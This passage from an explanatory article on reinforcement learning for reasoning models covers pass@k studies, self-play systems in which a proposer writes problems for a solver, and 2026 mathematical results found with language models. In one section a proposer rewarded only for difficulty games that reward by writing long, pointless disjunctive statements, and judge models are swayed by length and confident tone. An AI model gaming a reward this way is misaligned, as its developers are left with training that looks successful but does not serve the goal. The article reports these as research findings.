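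Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points across the models and three sets of competition problems, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models had failed 538 problems. The final models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

Part of this gain came from outside the model. The teacher's solutions were few, but they covered exactly the problems that ordinary training could not use, and they demonstrated habits such as checking work halfway through and trying another method. Cai and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with no training, but they did not report results for a model trained only on the teacher's solutions. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the teacher's contribution from that of reinforcement learning.

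Some of the starting scores also look too low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 23 percent of the 2024 AIME problems and 12 percent of the 2025 problems with 256 attempts at each. In a later study, the base model of the same name and size solved 68 percent of problems from four years of the competition. If the test conditions hid abilities that Qwen3-8B already had, training may have partly restored them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also raised this model's pass@256 by 13 points on the 2024 problems and 24 points on the 2025 problems, which fits that explanation.

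### Which words does training change?

That later study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), examines what a trained model does differently at each token. Reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution, except that the trained model's most probable next token was used wherever it differed from the base model's.

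The trained model chose only about 4 percent of the tokens, yet the hybrid reached 18.4 percent accuracy, which recovered 90 percent of the gain from training. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution but made the wrong choice at certain points. One of these was the first word. The trained model always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same gave 35 percent of the gain.

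The later choices contributed more, and they were harder to imitate. Trained models often write "Wait" before checking a step, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted it at places chosen by a fixed rule, accuracy fell to 4.5 percent. Most of the trained model's changes were to ordinary words, and their value seems to depend on where they occur.

If reinforcement learning only made a base model's most likely solutions even more likely, a developer could get the same result without training. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a method that samples whole solutions roughly in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, which favours likely solutions much as a low temperature favours likely tokens. On the easier MATH500 problems, it recovered 18 to 27 percent of the gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME problems, it brought no consistent improvement. The method often ran out of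 space or repeated itself in long solutions, so a better version might do more. But the trained model seems to have learned which choices lead to correct answers, and the base model's probabilities are a poor guide to that.

With 256 attempts, the base and trained models were almost equal, as in Yue and colleagues' experiments, but the hybrid did better than either:

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
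|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 67.5% |

The hybrid's lead over the base model could be due to chance, but its lead over the trained model probably isn't. The trained model's choices can therefore help with hard problems even when its own pass@256 doesn't improve. One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the trained model's solutions are too similar. In 16 attempts at a problem, it produced about 3 different openings, while the hybrid produced 10 and the base model nearly 16. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created solutions the base model could never have written.

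### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts a correct answer even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that this matters more as k grows, especially when the answers are numbers from a small range. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get 23 percent of the problems right at least once in 256 attempts, and 64 percent in 1,024. Guessing also favours base models, because their answers vary more.

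Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from lucky guesses. They read the solutions to the hardest school word problems that the models had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. On the AIME, they found one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out an unclear case. They also removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because a model could sometimes guess the answer without reasoning, and the results on the other 18 were similar. The curves also crossed in programming, where a correct answer is harder to guess because a program has to pass many tests.

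Even careful readers can miss errors. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions as examples of the base model's correct reasoning, but one contains two arithmetic mistakes. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The formula is right, so the solution was more than a guess, but a strict marker would not accept it.

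Using another model to check the reasoning has not solved the problem. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) examined a version of pass@k in which a model must approve the reasoning before an answer counts. When the researchers inserted errors into the reasoning, the checking models' approval rates barely changed. But people who inspected a sample of solutions for *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found that valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers. Lucky guesses probably inflate the base models' scores without explaining all of their success.

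### Small models and short training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and much of it from models with 8 billion or fewer. The training was also often short. Yue and colleagues' own 450-step run involved about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth as many as in R1-Zero's training, and it reused the same 2,000 problems. They leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model at large k. When they increased the number of attempts per problem in training from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher.

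The result also depends on the subject. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a method for training a model on its own output. A model trained this way stayed ahead of its base model for up to 128 attempts on four sets of mathematics problems, but on a test of general reasoning the base model caught up after four attempts.

### When does a rare success count as an ability?

Being able to produce a correct answer in principle is too weak a test of whether a model has an ability. A language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability, so it could already write any solution by chance. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would include a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could also have played a brilliant game by chance, but nobody would say it already knew how to play Go.

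A more useful test is whether somebody could find the solution in a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues' limit of about a thousand is reasonable for a short mathematics problem, but only if something can recognise the right answer. With a proof checker, a success rate of 1 percent is useful, because the checker can find a valid proof among a few hundred attempts. Someone who asks for medical advice and gets 256 different replies has no such checker, so pass@1 is a much closer measure of what the model can do for them.

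The distinction between creating an ability and bringing one out is also less clear when a solution has many steps. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will solve the problem 36 percent of the time. The base model could already do every step, but it would almost never have produced the complete solution. The trained model would also solve 13 percent of problems that need 40 such steps, compared with about one in a trillion for the base model, and that is a high enough success rate for reinforcement learning to continue.

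## Can a language model set its own problems, as game programs set their own games?

Language models can write problems for themselves and improve by solving them, but in most experiments the improvement levels off or reverses within a few rounds. A model learns most from problems it solves about half the time, and a fixed collection runs short of these as the model gets better. A Go program playing itself avoids this shortage because its opponent improves along with it. Researchers have tried to get the same effect with language models by training a "proposer" to write problems for a "solver".

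### A proposer and a solver

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave both roles to a single model. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input. The system runs the program to get the correct output, and discards any program that crashes or gives different outputs when run twice.

As the solver, the model sees part of this material and has to work out the rest. Suppose the program sorts a list of numbers and removes repeats, so that 3, 1, 3, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python can check all three kinds of answer. If the task is to find an input, any list that produces the right output is correct.

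*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics questions and no outside judge. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer serves as the answer key. In each round, the researchers first train the Challenger against a fixed Solver and have it write 8,000 questions. They then train the Solver on the questions for which three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one.

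"Zero" in these names means that nobody supplied problems or answers for this stage of training. Both systems start from models pretrained on human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters.

### Rewarding problems of the right difficulty

R-Zero's Challenger receives the reward

r = 1 − 2 |p − ½|,

where p is the share of the Solver's answers that match its most common answer. If that answer is correct, p is also the solve rate. A smaller term is subtracted for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Absolute Zero's proposer instead receives 1 − p, where p is the true solve rate, except that problems the solver always or never solves earn nothing:

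| Solve rate | R-Zero's reward | Absolute Zero's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe Absolute Zero's reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but it is highest for problems that the solver nearly always fails. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared this reward with R-Zero's within one system. The trained model averaged 40.7 percent on a range of tests with Absolute Zero's reward and 43.6 percent with R-Zero's. SPICE's own reward, which like R-Zero's is highest when the solver succeeds half the time but falls off more gently on either side, gave 44.9 percent.

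### How much do the models improve?

Absolute Zero improved every model that its developers tried. The table shows averages over coding and mathematics tests:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter coding model practised only on code, but it improved more in mathematics than in coding. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 percent, and its coding score from 56.6 to 61.6 percent.

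Zhao and colleagues report that this model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on curated problems. But this model started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B, while the other started from the ordinary version. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary version, it scored 46.8 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for the other model, which had trained on 57,000 mathematics problems. Coming this close without any supplied problems is still notable.

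R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven sets of mathematics problems from 42.6 to 49.9 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained about 5 points, and two models derived from Llama gained 2 to 3. Qwen3-4B-Base also improved from 26.3 to 31.2 percent on three tests of more general reasoning.

Training the proposer seemed to matter more in R-Zero than in Absolute Zero. With an untrained Challenger, R-Zero's mathematics score reached only 45.0 percent, so training the Challenger provided about two-thirds of the gain. In Absolute Zero, leaving the proposer untrained reduced a 7-point gain by only 1.4 points. One possible reason is that Absolute Zero shows its proposer some past problems and asks for something different, which may provide much of the variety that training would otherwise have to produce. Removing those examples lowered the score by 3 points.

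### Why progress stalls

R-Zero's gains did not last. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, performed best after one round and then got worse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern for a method in which a model trains on answers it has labelled itself. A 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 percent over three rounds, and further rounds added little or lowered it.

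One cause is that the answer a model gives most often can be wrong. Suppose the Solver answers a question with 12 five times, 15 three times and 20 twice, and the correct answer is 15. The Challenger gets the maximum reward for the question, and the Solver then trains on 12 as the correct answer. R-Zero's reward makes this more likely, because it favours questions on which the Solver's answers are divided. According to Liu and colleagues, the share of R-Zero's answer keys that were correct fell from 79 to 63 percent during training.

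Problems can also be worded differently but require the same calculation. Filling a 600-litre tank at 20 litres a minute and icing 600 buns at 20 a minute both require dividing 600 by 20. R-Zero penalises questions that share too many words, and its mathematics score dropped by 3.3 points without this penalty. But comparing words would not reveal that the tank and bun problems are the same.

Even strong models repeat themselves when they have no existing tasks to start from. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds of task each model produced. The estimates were 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4, 11.1 for GPT-5.5, and lower for the other models. When they used 175 existing tasks as seeds, the best method reached 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the seeds themselves.

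A problem can be new, correctly checked and of the right difficulty, and still be pointless. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in formal mathematics, where the proof checker Lean rejects invalid proofs. They wanted a solver model to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed statements, and trained a proposer to write easier, related ones for practice. When they rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, it eventually wrote mostly statements of the form "A or B or C", with conclusions nearly ten times as long as those in the original set. The solver proved more of these practice statements than under the full method, but fewer of the original 3,323.

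There is no rule for what makes a practice problem good. A Go program trains by trying to win games, which is also what people want it to do. A practice problem in mathematics is valuable only if solving it helps with something else, and a solve rate doesn't measure that. Chen and colleagues likewise distinguish checking whether an answer is right from choosing which questions are worth answering. Stronger verifiers help only with the checking.

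The solver can also stop giving the proposer useful feedback. In one of Bailey and colleagues' experiments, a common reinforcement learning algorithm quickly made the solver's attempts nearly identical. The solver then solved most problems either every time or never, so the proposer received almost no reward and could not learn. An algorithm that trained the solver only on problems it solved at most half the time kept its attempts varied.

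### Guiding the proposer

Bailey and colleagues' remedy is a third role, the Guide. The proposer sees a target statement that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler one related to it. The Guide then scores how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem is. The proposer's reward is

reward = difficulty score × Guide's score.

Suppose the solver proves a convoluted statement in two of eight attempts, so its difficulty score is 0.75. If the Guide gives it 0.2, the reward is 0.15. A clear, relevant statement proved in four of eight attempts has a difficulty score of 0.5, but its reward is 0.45 if the Guide gives it 0.9. The researchers give a difficulty score of zero to statements that the solver never proves and to the easiest 30 percent of each batch.

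With the Guide, the proposer's statements stayed about as short and simple as the originals through 200 rounds. Bailey and colleagues extrapolate that the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the targets with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. This difference is small, since the estimate moved by about 1.1 points when they randomly left out half the data. Showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more. When the proposer had neither the unsolved targets nor the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone.

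An untrained proposer helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer wrote. AlphaProof also used a fixed model to write variations of hard problems, so it might eventually reach the same limit.

The trained solver had 7 billion parameters, and it proved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same series. The larger model had only four attempts at each target, while the solver made about 1,600 during training, which makes the result less surprising. Stronger evidence is that self-play solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 targets that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though it also used about twice as many attempts in total.

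People supplied part of the Guide's judgement. During a long trial run, the researchers looked for flaws in the generated problems and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise those flaws. The Guide also stayed fixed during training. Bailey and colleagues expect that solving the hardest problems will require a Guide that learns which practice problems lead to solutions.

In some subjects, people can describe a good problem more exactly. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on planning problems, such as how a factory should divide its machines between products to make the most profit. The proposer writes each problem both in words and as equations, and standard optimisation software finds the best possible result from the equations. The solver sees only the words.

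The OPT-Zero system rewards problems whose constraints depend on each other. For example, if every product has its own machine, the solver can plan each product separately, but if products share machines, it has to plan them together. This reward worked better than one based on solve rates. But the software can't check whether the words describe the same problem as the equations, so some problems with exact answers may be badly worded.

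### Drawing problems from documents

Liu and colleagues argue that when the proposer and solver have the same information, the proposer can produce little that is new to the solver. SPICE therefore gives the proposer a document that the solver cannot see. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the document, so the answer key doesn't depend on a vote.

One document gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated one about a planet whose moon is as wide as ours and 374,000 kilometres away. Seen from the planet, the moon exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun, and the question is how far away the star is. The star is about 400 times as wide as the moon, so it must be about 400 times as far away, at about 150 million kilometres. This matches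 the Earth–Sun distance in the document, but the solver has to reason to find it.

Liu and colleagues trained four models on questions from 20,000 documents and compared the results with their own runs of the other methods. These are averages over 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 43.0% |
| R-Zero | 39.5% | 46.3% |
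| Absolute Zero | 40.7% | 46.5% |
| Questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| SPICE | 44.9% | 48.7% |

In a separate test on the smaller model, SPICE reached 43.9 percent with documents and 40.7 percent without them. Both the proposer and the solver kept improving during training. A solver saved early in training correctly answered 55 percent of the questions the proposer wrote at that stage, but only 35 percent of those from the final proposer. The final solver correctly answered 85 percent of the early questions.

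The kind of document also mattered. Using only mathematical web pages gave the highest mathematics scores, and using only general documents gave the highest general-reasoning scores. This suggests that the documents supply relevant content as well as variety. But people wrote that content, so SPICE is partly a way to get more out of human text, as rephrasing is. A document can also be wrong, and the proposer can misread it.

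### Judging open-ended answers

No answer key can settle which of two letters of condolence is better, but a developer can ask another model to judge. Yu and colleagues show that length, formatting or a confident tone can easily mislead such judges. They tested nine models on 150 examples chosen to include these misleading features. The models preferred the better answer only 36 to 54 percent of the time without written criteria, and 64 to 84 percent of the time with them.

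Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, avoid a judge altogether. Their proposer writes a question and a hint. The solver answers without the hint, and the system then measures how much less likely that answer becomes when the solver can see it:

δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)].

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is ln 2, or about 0.69. The proposer's reward increases with δ, with penalties for long hints and repeated questions. Training then makes the answer the solver gave with the hint more likely relative to the one it gave without it.

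Suppose the question is how to get candle wax off a tablecloth, and the hint is to freeze the wax so that it cracks. If the solver had suggested hot water, the hint should make that answer less likely and lead to a better one. But a bad hint, such as scrubbing the wax with sand, might also make the original answer less likely. A large δ shows that the hint moved the solver away from its original answer, but the new answer may be worse. Huang and colleagues prove that their method works in a simplified setting, but the proof assumes that hinted answers are usually better than the originals.

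G-Zero gained 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended replies, and 5.21 points on a mathematics competition. The competition result is more convincing because its answers are objectively right or wrong, while a language model judges the replies in AlpacaEval.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) keeps a judge but trains it along with the proposer and solver, so that it doesn't fall behind as the solver improves. The judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it, rather than from its own verdicts. For example, the solver's answer should be better than the proposer's, because only the solver has practised answering. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task should also be better than one written in a single attempt.

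J-Zero scored an average of 4.2 points higher than earlier methods on tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on open-ended ones. It improved for at least ten rounds, while R-Zero and G-Zero got worse after two. However, the judge was an existing 8-billion-parameter model that could already score answers, so the system did not learn its standards from scratch. The expected ranking of two answers can also be wrong. For example, if a model splits a short story into parts and writes each one separately, the result may be less coherent than a story written in one go.

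### A condition for lasting improvement

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) argues that self-play keeps improving a model only if the learnable information in its data increases each round. Liu, Qi and colleagues estimate this information with epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of learnable structure. By this measure, a model learns nothing from a program that returns its input unchanged, because the program is too simple.

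In a small-scale repeat of Absolute Zero's kind of training, epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, fluctuated sharply instead of rising. Meanwhile, the solver got worse and the proposer's problems fell into a few patterns. Tasks that involved writing a program contained much more learnable structure than tasks that involved predicting an input or output.

Liu and colleagues propose that developers pass the solver's improvements back to the proposer and verifier, give the model more parameters or more reasoning time as the data become richer, and let the system look for outside information that suits its current ability. SPICE does part of this, but it picks its documents at random.

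The condition may be too strict, since a model could presumably keep improving if it learned as much in each round as in the one before. AlphaGo Zero improved for 40 days with a network of fixed size and no outside information, so a growing network and outside information are not necessary in every field. Meeting the condition also does not guarantee that training is useful, since the structure a model learns may not help with the tasks people care about, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

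### Which parts of a game do these systems replace?

Games provide exact rules, an undisputed result, a well-matched opponent and cheap play. A proposer that earns rewards for suitable difficulty takes the place of the opponent, and the systems differ mainly in what they use for the rules and the result:

| System | Substitute for the rules and result | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | The solver's most common answer | A reliable answer key |
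| Absolute Zero | Python | A way to recognise useful problems |
| Self-play with a Guide | Lean | A Guide that improves with the solver |
| OPT-Zero | Optimisation software | A check that the words match the equations |
| SPICE | Answers taken from documents | A check on the documents and questions |
| G-Zero | The effect of a hint | Evidence that the hint improved the answer |
| J-Zero | A judge that keeps learning | An outside check on the judge |

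Self-play also takes a lot of compute. The main run with a Guide generated over 6 billion tokens to work on 3,323 statements, many of them at school level.

Unlike game programs, these systems need pretraining on human-written problems before they can propose their own, and that pretraining also influences what they propose. Yu and colleagues found that different models wrote markedly different kinds of problems when given no seed tasks, and they attribute this to differences in pretraining.

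## Have language models found things that no human text contained?

Yes. In 2026, language models proved theorems nobody had proved before and disproved conjectures that most experts believed. They also designed new proteins that worked in a laboratory. What made these results possible is much less clear. Developers have disclosed little about how they trained the models, and the proof that mathematicians have discussed most openly relied heavily on ideas already in the literature.

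### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Rescaling a large grid gives more. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a typical grid point has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances one unit, which gives about 8n pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the number of pairs per point still grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that this is true of every arrangement.

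An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026 by proving that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026).

Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain what was new. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model used an endless sequence of number systems, each more complex than the last, and kept the range of the points fixed. A natural next step from Erdős's grid is to take more and more points from a single richer system. Sawin calculated that this only gives Erdős's result again, whichever system one chooses, so there seems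 to be no reason to try richer systems.

Number theorists already knew how to build such sequences and had used them to design error-correcting codes. Another step of the proof resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh. The new idea was to let the complexity grow without limit in a problem about points in a plane. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the *Remarks*, had once used number systems of limited complexity to look for a counterexample. He thought of increasing the complexity but found the idea "very scary" because it often fails and is hard to think through.

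The nine mathematicians also published a shorter version of the proof. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal version for the proof checker Lean. This formal version takes two earlier theorems as given.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so it can be reversed locally. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, was that a map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can also be reversed as a whole by another polynomial map.

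In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the three points

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0). Someone who knows only the output therefore can't tell which point it came from. Checking this takes a short calculation, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed it with the proof checker Isabelle.

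Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao points out that the determinant of a map like this could have well over a thousand non-constant terms, all of which must cancel. Three polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

Tao's explanation uses familiar facts about polynomials. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be written as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. A map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one is locally reversible when the two share no root, because a small change to the cubic doesn't obscure which root came from the linear factor. But the cubic alone doesn't show which of the three pairs produced it. Surprisingly, a suitable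 family of these pairs can be described by three ordinary coordinates, and Tao had no fully satisfactory geometric reason for this.

Mathematicians worked out this geometric account after they had the formula, so it doesn't show how the model or the people working with it found the map. Gao (2026) reports in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* that an infinite family of counterexamples appeared a day after the first, and a geometric explanation three days later. Gao then studied examples in every dimension above two, with help from Claude Fable 5.

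### Matrix multiplication and unique games

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had brought it to about 2.37. It can't be below 2, because the answer has n² entries. In October 2026, OpenAI published methods that bring the exponent arbitrarily close to 9/4, or 2.25. In November, it published a proof that no method can have a lower exponent. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that the calculation needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted.

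The lower bound comes from a seemingly unrelated problem, checking whether a list contains repeats, which can be done by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. Kasanmascheff outlines the argument in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*. If matrix multiplication had an exponent below 9/4, many networks that check lists for repeats could be compressed into one. That network would be too small to do the job, which is a contradiction.

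The proof therefore has to establish a minimum size for list-checking networks. The computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that this minimum was a major result in itself, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. It grows faster than the length of the list, which nobody had proved for general circuits on a comparable problem since research began in the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced this result, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had realised its importance. The written matrix proof allows division, but the Lean version covers only methods without it.

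The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, concerns equations such as x₁ − x₂ = 3, where only remainders after division by a large prime matter. Under the conjecture, even when some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in general if P ≠ NP. This implies that the best known approximations to many optimisation problems are essentially the best possible.

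Proofs in this area use codes, which are ways of writing out a solution with enough redundancy that a checker can test it by reading a few symbols. Earlier attempts used two standard codes, the long code and the Hadamard code, and got stuck. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Podcast about the Topic* that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, said the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code". Lean checked the proof, and Moshkovitz then studied it with other experts, including Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture.

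This proof was one of 372 results that OpenAI released together. Aaronson reports that the company had tried its model on about 4,000 problems, so the model solved roughly one in eleven. In November, Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others confirmed that the proof passes Lean's checks and shortened it to as few as 76,000 lines.

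### AlphaEvolve and designed proteins

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published exactly how their models found these proofs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, is better documented. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, a second program that scores results. A language model reads some earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes. The system runs each new program, scores it, and saves the promising ones to show the model in later rounds.

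AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Strassen's method is applied twice. When the new method is used recursively on larger matrices, the number of multiplications grows with an exponent of about 2.79, so it was never the best method for very large ones. But the result was new and exact, and anyone can check it by multiplying out the formulas.

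The programs AlphaEvolve generated earlier in the search are synthetic text, but its language model reads them as part of its instructions and doesn't train on them. The system can therefore make a discovery without new training, though the model had already learned to program from its original training data.

A program can't always evaluate what a model produces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how the company's models designed proteins to attach to chosen target molecules, a common first step in developing a drug. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and UA.News reported that about 11 percent of the designs worked. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose candidates.

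A model can write a protein sequence that no text contains, but whether the protein binds is a physical fact that the model can only predict. Laboratory tests showed which 11 percent of its predictions were right.

### What made the results possible?

The unit distance proof clearly drew on the human literature, and Alon and colleagues trace most of its steps to earlier papers. They also quote the model's written reasoning, which suggests very complex algebraic arrangements as a possible source of counterexamples and concludes that "Number fields deserve a closer look." The model used existing tools in a way that their inventors had not published.

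OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the model behind the unit distance proof. It describes the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics, but its announcement doesn't describe the training data. A year earlier, OpenAI's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad had used general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks instead of formal proof checkers, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that reinforcement learning contributed in 2026 too.

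Some of the models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, trained on synthetic data. Astra produced ten new mathematical results that OpenAI announced around the start of August. But the developers haven't publicly linked synthetic data to any particular discovery. To measure synthetic data's contribution, a developer would have to train a similar model without it and give both models the same problems.

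The evidence about search while answering is better. Aaronson reports that the model behind the 372 results used about three hours of computing per solved problem, at the level of OpenAI's most expensive public service. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that, for the August results, the company had not spent much on each problem and could go much further. Brown also said the model had failed on other major problems.

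The importance of tools varies. AlphaEvolve depends completely on its evaluator. OpenAI says it did not build a system to search through proof strategies for the unit distance problem, and Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics "in one shot". People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the explanation. The startup Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model inside its own research software to prove a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about quantum computing. In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) says he doesn't know how much the software contributed.

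### Whose idea was it?

Even complete information about training might not show where an idea came from. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 AI agents had shown that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

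A proof doesn't show whether the agents found the method themselves or a person gave them a hint that narrowed their search. Even a short hint, if it rules out all but one of a thousand possible approaches, can save nearly all of the search without appearing anywhere in the proof.

Published ideas are also hard to trace. The number theorist Melanie Matchett Wood notes in the *Remarks* that OpenAI's unit distance paper did not properly cite closely related work. If a person had written the paper, readers would assume that the author didn't know about that work, but a model has in some sense read all of it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports similar complaints about the academic rigour of the August results.

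One of those results was in quantum computing, on a problem Henry Yuen had worked on for years. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen describes a proof that starts where his own paper stopped, uses tricks that researchers in another field probably know, and then makes a leap that he found opaque. So an expert could recognise the source of some of the proof, but not all of it.

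### New combinations or new concepts?

Tom Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models recombine known ideas and do not form new concepts. The unit distance proof fits this description fairly well. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, was less surprised once he learned that the result was a counterexample and that it generalised Erdős's own construction. He thinks people missed it because finding it required knowing the right part of number theory and spending a long time trying to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed. Wood believes a suitable group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had worked on the problem for as long as they spent studying the model's proof.

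Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, suggests a way to make the comparison more precise. The difficulty of a proof could be the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the total effort is roughly

2ᵏ + t,

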